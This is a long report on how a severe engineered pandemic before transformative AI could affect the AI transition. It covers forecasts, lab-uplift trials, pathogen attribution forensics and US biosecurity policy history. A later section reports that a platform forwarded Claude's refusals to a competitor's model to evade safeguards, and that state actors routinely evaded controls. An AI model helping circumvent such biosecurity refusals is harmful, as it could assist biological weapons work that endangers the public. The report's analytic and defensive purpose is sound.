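# How a major engineered pandemic before transformative AI would change the AI transition

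## What the scenario is and how likely experts think it is

An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that people deliberately altered or built, whether they released it on purpose or by accident. Nobody has shown that any past pandemic began this way. This report considers a future engineered pandemic that kills a great many people, but not everyone, before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The AI transition is the period in which companies and governments develop such AI, deploy it and settle who controls it.

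The argument that a survivable pandemic could alter humanity's long-term future depends on timing, because populations recover from pandemics. Europe regained its numbers roughly two centuries after the Black Death. The argument's first premise is that the AI transition may fix some things for a very long time, such as which governments or companies hold the most capable systems, and whether those systems pursue the aims their developers intended. The second is that these outcomes depend on conditions during the transition, namely the laws in force, relations between the great powers, and how much time and care developers can take. A pandemic shortly beforehand could change all of those conditions, and the change could outlast the recovery from the disease. Anyone who rejects either premise has much less reason to treat this pandemic differently from one in another century. Even if both premises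 are true, the change could be for the better or the worse.

### Three bands of severity

"A great many people" could mean one person in 300 or one in eight, and those losses would leave the world in very different positions. The table therefore divides the scenario into three bands by the share of the world's people killed, and converts each band into numbers of deaths at today's population of about 8.3 billion.

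| Band | Share of people killed | Deaths at today's population | Historical yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-scale | Under 1% | Under 83 million | COVID-19: 15 to 35 million excess deaths, about 0.2% to 0.45% of the world |
| 1918-scale | 1% to 10% | 83 to 830 million | 1918 influenza: about 50 million deaths, about 2.8% of the world |
| Mass-mortality | Over 10% | Over 830 million | Black Death: about half of Europe, close to 10% of the world from Europe alone |

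The COVID-19 figure counts excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years. The range is wide because many countries kept poor death records. Even the top of the range is below half of one percent.

The tolls of 50 million for the 1918 influenza and half of Europe for the Black Death come from *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), an overview for BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on biosecurity. Both figures are rounded, and historians dispute them. Estimates for 1918 run from under 20 million to 100 million, in a world of about 1.8 billion people, so the true share could be anywhere from 1% to over 5%. The same share of today's population as the usual figure of 50 million would be about 230 million deaths. The Black Death is close to the 10% threshold for the mass-mortality band. Europe held perhaps 80 million of the world's 400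 million or so people in the 1340s, so the loss of half of Europe was about 10% of the world's population. The plague also killed very large numbers in the Middle East and North Africa, which takes the total past 10%, though a lower estimate for Europe would bring it back towards the threshold. No better-documented pandemic comes near the mass-mortality band, and how a modern economy would respond to such losses is largely a matter of inference.

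### Three cases of cause

The political response would also depend on what people believed about the disease's origin. Investigators might show that whoever made the pathogen had help from an AI model. They might instead show that somebody engineered it but find no proof that AI played a part, either because it did not or because the evidence is gone. Or the origin might stay in dispute, as the origin of COVID-19 has. The first case matters most for AI policy, but it may be the hardest to establish because proof of AI help would be hard to obtain.

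The expectation that proof of AI help would turn the public against AI companies dates back to at least 2023. That year, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* predicted that after even one instance of mass death, the models' creators would be blamed, might owe damages greater than the worth of any single company, and would face "extremely harsh regulations". The paper makes this political forecast as part of its argument for keeping certain virology papers out of training data.

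Predicting the political response to a pandemic requires knowing both how severe it is and what caused it. Suppose a pandemic kills 3% of the world's people, about 250 million, and police recover records showing that the attacker used a commercial chatbot to work through laboratory problems. Legislatures and courts still function, and they have a specific company to act against. In a second case, the death toll is the same but there are no records, and two governments accuse each other's laboratories. People blame the foreign rival, and the chatbot's maker may receive public money to design vaccines. In a third case, police have the records but the pandemic kills 15%. The case against the company is as strong as in the first, but the officials who would bring it are short of staff and busy supplying food and power and burying the dead.

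### The expert estimates

The most detailed set of expert forecasts on AI and human-caused epidemics is a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts held a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

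The institute asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. Participants then re-estimated this probability under thirteen hypothetical advances in AI. If AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the experts' median estimate rose to 1.5%, five times the baseline. Some of the other advances had effects of similar size.

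Most participants did not expect AI to reach that standard until after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

The study also covered safeguards, using a different hypothetical in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% when participants assumed that AI companies would keep their best models' parameters private and guard against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions), and that the major economies would require firms selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove nearly nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added, provided that everyone concerned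 adopted them and they worked.

The threshold of 100,000 deaths is far below the scale of the scenario in this report. The low estimate of COVID-19 deaths is 150 times larger, and the 1918-scale band starts at more than 800 times the threshold. An event in any of the upper bands must be less likely than one that passes 100,000 deaths, but the study does not show how much less likely. "Human-caused" is also a broader term than "engineered" because it includes the release of an unaltered pathogen.

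Selection bias is another weakness. The institute approached about 1,500 experts, and only around 3% completed the survey, which they had been warned could take five to fifteen hours. People who give that much time to a questionnaire on AI and epidemics probably worry about the subject more than their colleagues do. But the superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their accuracy on other subjects, gave similar answers.

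Forecasts also exist for larger events, but less of the reasoning behind them is public. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked participants how likely a pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity. The organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main rounds because written arguments might have spread dangerous ideas. They collected only probabilities for these questions, so outsiders have little to check.

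### What AI can do in biology, and what it adds in a laboratory

AI has now met the condition in the experts' conditional forecast, so the risk in 2028 is 1.5% if the forecast is taken at face value. Whether it should be depends on how far skill on a written test carries over to laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that together model making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Four people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be statistically meaningful. Participants with AI tended to get further through the individual steps.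 Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it could not rule out a modest one.

The result surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it, and the median guess for the group with AI was 27%. The same people put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, under a slightly wider definition that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So this later panel, which answered after AI had passed the virology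 test, gave estimates near the old baseline and far below 1.5%. The two panels had different members, which weakens the comparison, and the second panel's initial estimates varied widely, with a quarter of its members giving 0.005% or less and another quarter giving 1% or more. Its members also said they would raise their estimates, to a median of 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

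Such a repeat might well have a different result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one of the core tasks, many participants had failed at the planning stage, before manual skill mattered, often because the models gave them bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. At most 29 of the 77 people with AI had started the hands-on part of that task with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them completed it, a far better rate than the original figures suggested. This matters because people who play down the risk from AI in biology usually appeal to tacit knowledge, the skills people acquire only by practice. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia,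 Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on that barrier.

Other specialists are less sure. When the Federation of American Scientists convened more than 50 experts in June 2025, some thought that general-purpose models were making sensitive work accessible to more people. Others replied that experiments vary too much, and depend too much on practical skill, for anyone to say how fast AI help would produce real capability. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) also records a complaint that research shaping policy in 2025 had tested models built in 2022. The trial by Hong and colleagues has the same problem to a lesser degree.

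In April 2026 SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher on the written Virology Capabilities Test than every human expert who had taken it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about new weapons for the earlier Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

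In November, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 still did not cross the threshold for new weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without it, but graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the company's decision but doubts that this kind of exercise would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

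Members of the public cannot access the full capabilities of these systems. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model in two forms: a public version with strong biology safeguards, and a less restricted version that biomedical organisations must apply to use. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic stopped five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved research to enhance dangerous viruses. The company took the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" were routinely evading its controls and running large programmes of dual-use research, which could serve either good or harmful ends. It did not read them as a sign of imminent attack.

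### How long the "before" may last

The scenario requires the pandemic to come before transformative AI, so its likelihood depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. Forecasts of that date differ by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the survey asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are similar but the answers are 69 years apart, which is a reason not to rely on any single median. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before.

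Those researchers answered before any of the models described above existed. Some heads of leading AI companies expect transformative AI within a few years. The main reason to take such short forecasts seriously is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that work at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. In September, though, Anthropic still rated its model well below its human researchers.

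The scenario depends on when the pandemic starts. In three years, the companies, laws and rivalries would be roughly those of 2026, but in thirty years, both AI and the defences against disease could have changed a good deal.

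## Finding out whether a pandemic was engineered, by whom and with AI help

People arguing about the origin of a pandemic often conflate three questions: whether anyone engineered the pathogen, who released it, and whether AI made a material difference to what they did. For example, a laboratory can leak an unaltered virus, a thief can release a strain that somebody else designed, and an attacker can consult a chatbot every day but learn nothing they couldn't have found in a textbook.

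*The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the evidence into context (who fell ill, where, and what else was going on there), intelligence (informers, intercepted messages, surveillance) and technical forensics on the pathogen. If the alteration is large, the genome alone can firmly establish that the pathogen was engineered. It may also narrow the list of likely designers. But someone else may have released the pathogen, and finding that person usually takes context and intelligence. AI help leaves no reliable mark on a genome, so proof of it has to come from computers, company records and witnesses. Investigators can therefore expect to be most confident about whether the pathogen was engineered, less confident about who was responsible, and least confident about whether AI helped.

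### Detecting engineering

The main public figures on detection come from FELIX, a six-year programme funded by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not* (2023) describes how the lab tested the competing tools. Its scientists and their partners made nearly 200 harmless samples, with changes ranging from long insertions to a single letter of DNA, and hid some of them in soil and gut material. IARPA wanted tools that caught 90% of engineered organisms and wrongly flagged no more than 1% of natural ones. The individual computer models caught 55% to 70%. A combination of them caught about 72% and met the false-alarm target.

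With those error rates, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose investigators initially think an engineered origin and a natural one are equally likely. A positive result would raise the probability of engineering to about 99%, because engineered samples test positive 72 times as often as natural ones. A negative result would lower it only to about 22%, because the tools miss more than a quarter of engineered samples. If the investigators had initially put the probability at 1%, even a positive result would raise it only to about 42%.

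*Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) reports a blind test of one FELIX system on 100 samples. The system detected 37 of the 60 samples that contained inserted DNA and wrongly flagged two of the other 40. Human experts who reviewed the raw output found slightly more of the engineered samples, but they wrongly flagged eight of the 40 and took five days, while the software took less than two hours. Small edits were harder to find than insertions because they resemble natural variation. The test is a weak guide to how the system would perform in a pandemic, since nearly all the samples were bacteria, yeasts or plants. Only one of the 60 samples with inserted DNA was a virus, an influenza, and the system missed it.

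False alarms can be a problem too. In a test by its developers, *Synsor*, another detection tool, labelled 16 of 517 stretches of DNA from natural yeast genomes as engineered. That is only 3.1%, but each of the four datasets contained at least three false alarms, so anyone who treated a single flag as proof would have declared all four engineered.

Investigators of a real pandemic would have advantages that these tests left out: thousands of copies of the same genome from patients, the genomes of related viruses for comparison, and specialists with months to spend on one organism. They would probably recognise a large insertion in a known virus, but they might never be able to tell whether a few small changes were engineered.

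AI does not yet do this work reliably. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) tested AI agents on analysing pathogen genomes, and they succeeded on 35% of the tasks that involved characterising genetic engineering. Their most common error was to notice the engineering but mistake its type or its place in the genome. Specialised software may have improved faster. In the final round of a contest that ended in July 2026, teams had 24 hours to search 600 to 800 terabytes of data for signs that someone had altered or released a pathogen. An official quoted by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) spoke of "orders of magnitude improvements over current tools". DARPA announced the winners without accuracy figures, so nobody can yet compare their results with the 72% from FELIX.

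### Identifying the designer

Once investigators know that a sequence is engineered, they can ask whose work it resembles. Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result using different genetic parts, from different sources, joined in different ways. Their choices partly depend on their training, their habits and the materials already in their laboratory. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, found that often no single feature points to a particular laboratory, but a combination of common choices does.

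Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise these combinations using data from Addgene, a repository through which laboratories share plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into cells. The classifier learns to match most of the plasmid sequences to the laboratories that deposited them, and is then tested on the rest. For each test sequence, it scores every laboratory in the database, and the researchers count how often the right one comes first or among the top ten. In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020) kept plasmids derived from one another together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the classifier could score well by recognising near-copies. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports on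 a public contest in which 299 teams worked on the same data.

| Classifier | Right laboratory ranked first | Right laboratory in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | 85% |
| Contest winner, in Crook and colleagues | 82% | 95% |
| Four prizewinners combined, in Crook and colleagues | 83% | 95% |

Such classifiers may be more useful for clearing suspects than for naming a culprit. The combined model needed a list of 177 candidates out of 1,314 to be 99% sure of including the true source. That list is far too long to support an accusation, but it would clear more than 1,100 other candidates, which could matter a great deal if two governments were accusing each other's laboratories. Alley and colleagues also tried to predict the country of origin. A simple model distinguished American plasmids from foreign ones 84% of the time and identified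 the right country for 76% of the foreign ones.

A government weighing a response would want to know how far to trust a particular match, and the contest entries were bad at estimating this. For three of the four prizewinners, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of more than 23 percentage points. Crook and colleagues advise relying on the rankings more than on the probabilities. The earlier model by Alley and colleagues was less accurate, but after a correction its confidence was within 1.6 points of its accuracy on average.

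All these figures come from a much easier problem than a real investigation. The classifiers were tested on plasmids rather than whole viruses, and the laboratories in the database had published their work under their own names. A secret weapons programme or a lone attacker would probably not be in the database, and a classifier cannot identify a laboratory that was missing from its training data. Lewis and colleagues add that an attacker might imitate another group's habits, and that a classifier run on a natural pathogen could wrongly attribute it to a designer. They call 70% accuracy "far from a smoking gun", and 83% is still far from conclusive.

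### Four investigations

In 1977 a type of influenza virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier spread around the world from China and the Soviet Union. Within about a year, virologists had found that it closely matched strains from around 1950. Influenza mutates constantly, so a virus that had been spreading unnoticed among people would have changed far more. This one had most likely been kept frozen, and Lewis and colleagues cite the match as a sign that human activity caused the outbreak. But the genetic evidence could not show whether the virus came from a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial that went wrong, or who was responsible, and almost fifty years later no government has accepted responsibility.

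In 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological facility. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the facility, but some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible through much of the 1980s. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was to blame. Meselson then led a team that could collect evidence in the city only because the government had changed. The team interviewed families and used addresses and wind records to show that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on one day in April. It published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the leak, and few now dispute them.

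Investigators had much better conditions in the case of the anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States in 2001. The crime took place in their own country, the FBI had the envelopes and could compel witnesses, and within weeks scientists identified the strain as one that only a limited number of laboratories held. Even so, the FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI then concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court ever tested the case against him. The FBI closed the case in 2010. According to Alley and colleagues, the investigation lasted nearly ten years and cost $100 million, and the National Academy of Sciences afterwards found that the scientific evidence alone could not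 establish where the anthrax came from.

Officials agree more about whether the COVID-19 virus was engineered than about how it first reached people. Almost all US intelligence agencies judged that it was not genetically engineered, according to a summary declassified in 2023, but they split over whether it reached people from an animal or through a laboratory incident. The CIA had been undecided, but said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that the weight of the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals. The group could not exclude a laboratory leak because China had not supplied information it had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan. One member resigned shortly before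 the group's report was published, and three others asked the WHO to remove their names from it.

The dispute has since spread to the investigators themselves. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, accused Anthony Fauci, who headed the US government's infectious-disease institute during the pandemic, of steering spy agencies away from the lab-leak theory (Washington Examiner, *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*). Some intelligence records remain secret. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026), written for the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that a retired officer thinks the agencies could release more, because intelligence reports on the subject stayed readable after redaction. Seven years after the first cases, a laboratory accident and a natural spillover both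 have serious defenders.

Access to people, places and documents did more to settle these four cases than laboratory methods did. Scientists studying the 1977 virus and the anthrax letters found strong genetic clues within about a year, but the FBI took seven years to name Ivins publicly, and nobody has identified a culprit for 1977. Better classifiers would not have given investigators access to Soviet files in 1979 or Chinese ones in 2020. After a future pandemic, scientists could have the pathogen's genome within days and perhaps, within months, a good answer on whether it was engineered. Identifying whoever released it could take years, unless that person confessed or claimed responsibility. All four investigations also took place in countries with working laboratories and police forces, which might not survive a mass-mortality pandemic.

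### Proving that AI helped

Proof of AI help can come quickly when police already have a suspect. In January 2025, six days after a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, local police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. They had his body, his devices and the time of the explosion. In a pandemic, investigators might have no suspect, and the first recognised cases might appear weeks after the release and in another country.

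Investigators without a suspect would have to search AI companies' records for one, and those records may not exist. Companies commonly delete conversations after a set period unless they have been flagged as dangerous. A filter that failed to stop a harmful conversation may also have failed to flag it, so the most important conversations could have been deleted. A company that found an incriminating conversation might face ruinous lawsuits if it came forward. Courts can order disclosure only from companies in their jurisdiction, and only of records those companies have kept.

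An attacker might also have used several systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that general AI models and specialised biological software may together have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators examine either alone. Investigators would face the same problem, because each provider might hold only a harmless-looking part of the work. Kaelber (2026), who works on biological design himself, suggests in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the most important AI tools in the field are not chatbots. He argues that AI tools already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch. Many of these tools are free to download. If someone ran one, or an open-weight language model, on a private computer, no provider would have a record of it, and investigators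 would have to find the computer.

Providers do sometimes see what their users are doing, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes in detail the five cases of possible biological misuse already mentioned. In one, a safety filter blocked a grant application for work on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, and Anthropic's staff traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic could tell from the messages that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus, that the plan was at an early stage, and that Claude's help had been mainly clerical. In a third, a researcher revealed a toxin's identity to Anthropic by telling Claude to keep it vague in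 progress reports to a national programme.

Investigators looking back after a pandemic would know from the pathogen's genome what to search for. A conversation that described the genome's unusual alterations, dated before the first case, would be powerful evidence. Anthropic's staff did not have this advantage when they reviewed thirty days of activity connected with what the company calls adversarial state institutions. They found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, and had to judge which of many ambiguous projects were worrying.

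Anthropic's cases also show why misuse can be hard to trace. When Claude refused requests, the platform's developers sent them to a competitor's model, so no single company could see all the work. Some of the traffic passed through a service that did not store content. The operator returned within days of Anthropic banning the accounts. Intent was even harder to establish. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of people who worked for the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account, because the company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries,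 and nobody knows how many cases it missed.

Even a complete transcript would not settle whether AI made a material difference. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the few people who finished the core tasks with AI would each have had a long record of its help, yet about as many finished without it. To show that AI mattered in a real case, investigators would have to find the point where the attacker was stuck and the model supplied what was missing. Anthropic could make a rough judgement of that kind from the bird-flu messages, but investigators could not make one from a few surviving fragments of conversation.

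### What people would believe in the meantime

Governments and voters act before investigators finish. In the autumn of 2001, American news reports linked the anthrax letters to Iraq, citing a supposed chemical trace that turned out not to be there. Congress tightened the law on dangerous pathogens in 2002. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, reminded the UN Security Council of the letters while arguing that Iraq was hiding anthrax. The FBI did not name its eventual suspect, who worked at an army laboratory in Maryland, until 2008.

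The theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory has also gained wide belief and political influence without being proven, though it may turn out to be right. About two-thirds of Americans told the polling firm YouGov in early 2023 that the virus had definitely or probably come from a laboratory, when most of the agencies that had taken a position leaned the other way. The CIA came to favor the laboratory theory in January 2025, but with low confidence. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is nonetheless subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19".

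The same could happen with AI. The public might blame an AI company whose models played no part in the pandemic, because of a leaked transcript that may be fake or just because people know that chatbots can discuss virology. People might also reject a true finding if it came from a government that half the country distrusted, or from a company that wanted to discredit a rival. Lewis and colleagues hope that forensic methods will be harder to discredit once they are public and well understood, which would require scientists to publish and test them before the pandemic starts.

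## How past biological incidents changed the rules for dual-use research

In the United States, most rules on dangerous biological research have followed an incident. This history is the closest thing to evidence on how governments might respond to an engineered pandemic, and it shows that the number of deaths is a poor predictor of how strong the response will be. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and helped bring about criminal laws that are still in force. COVID-19 killed millions and may have started in a laboratory, but the main research policy that followed it never took effect.

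### A plague order and the anthrax letters

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker with links to the white-supremacist group Aryan Nations, used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection in Maryland. The supplier sent the vials, but its staff grew suspicious when Harris called to complain about slow delivery. Police found the vials unopened in his car. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order, and he received probation.

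Congress responded eleven months after the order with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996. The act required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents, and to regulate their transfer. From April 1997, laboratories that sent or received a select agent had to register and document each shipment. Laboratories that already held a select agent did not have to report it unless they shipped it.

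When the anthrax letters arrived in the autumn of 2001, the FBI had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. Congress then passed two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 26 October, 22 days after doctors confirmed the first case, made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful reason such as genuine research. The penalty was up to ten years in prison. The act also barred several groups from handling select agents, including people with serious criminal records and citizens of countries the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act followed in June 2002, after votes of 98 to 0 in the Senate and 425 to 1 in the House. It required almost everyone who held a select agent to register, and anyone with access to one to pass a federal background check.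 It extended these controls to diseases of crops and livestock.

These laws applied to named organisms, so a dangerous new, unlisted pathogen could fall outside the registration system. They also offered little protection against a trusted insider. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the culprit was an army scientist who went on working with anthrax for years under the new rules. In July 2010, five months after the FBI closed the case, President Barack Obama ordered closer vetting of people who handle the most dangerous agents. The detailed rules came out in 2012, eleven years after the attack. Congress could make unregistered possession a crime without knowing who had sent the letters, but the closer vetting came after the government had concluded that an insider was responsible.

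### Rules for experiments

The next controversy began in 2011 without anyone falling ill. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that altered H5N1 bird flu could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In December a federal advisory board asked the journals to withhold details. It reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers came out that year.

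About six months after the results became known, the government issued a policy on dual-use research that required federal agencies to review research they funded if it combined one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with one of seven types of experiment. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that H5N1 researchers had voluntarily halted their work during the controversy. They resumed in January 2013, and the government published two more policy documents a month later. Another policy in 2014 required universities to conduct their own reviews. Laboratories that took no federal money were exempt from all these policies.

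In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government building in Maryland, and news emerged that a federal laboratory had accidentally sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, but that October the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause affected about 20 projects, though roughly half later received exemptions.

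The accidents resulted from failures to inactivate, store and label pathogens properly and had little to do with those experiments, but they strengthened the position of scientists who had been campaigning against the H5N1 work since 2011. The pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS introduced a special review for research that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. The new system exempted surveillance and vaccine development, and in its first five years the department reviewed only a handful of projects.

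### COVID-19 and two policies that replaced each other

COVID-19 reopened the argument on a much larger scale. In a spending act of December 2022, Congress restricted federal support for risky pathogen research in countries of concern and told the White House to review its research policies, but left their design to the president. The White House issued a new policy in May 2024, more than four years after the first cases. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan prompted the change. The policy merged two systems of review and covered more experiments than before, though fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter control, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of The New York Times,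 but regretted that the public would learn so little about the projects under review.

Universities had prepared to apply the policy from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous. The deadline passed without a new policy. Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was still supporting risky virology.

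The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for any experiment that meets two conditions. The work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which can include a surge in hospital admissions or losses of agricultural trade. A new review body examines borderline projects before they can receive funding and may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no such concern. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

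Lipsitch was less impressed this time. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as expecting that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The wording supports this view, because many ordinary experiments could lead to one of the seven outcomes, so the policy's effect depends heavily on how officials interpret the broad second condition.

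The ban works through the terms of federal grants, and the government says that stopping such work nationwide would take new legislation. The policy does not change the select agent rules. It also permits purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials are to monitor AI in this field but the policy does not ban its use in hazardous projects.

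One passage of the policy gives agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, but another gives them until January 2027. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already on hold must stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place, so the suspension that began in 2025 continues until then.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

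A separate set of rules concerns companies that make DNA to order. In 2002 American scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. In 2006 journalists from The Guardian had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* suggests that the controversy may have encouraged industry and government to act. A federal advisory board called for screening the following year. HHS published draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and a final version in 2010. The guidance, which was voluntary, asked companies to check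 their customers and compare orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens.

The first attempt to require screening of synthetic DNA orders relied on research grants. Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), federally funded scientists were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Trump's May 2025 order called for a replacement within 90 days. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House whether a replacement existed.

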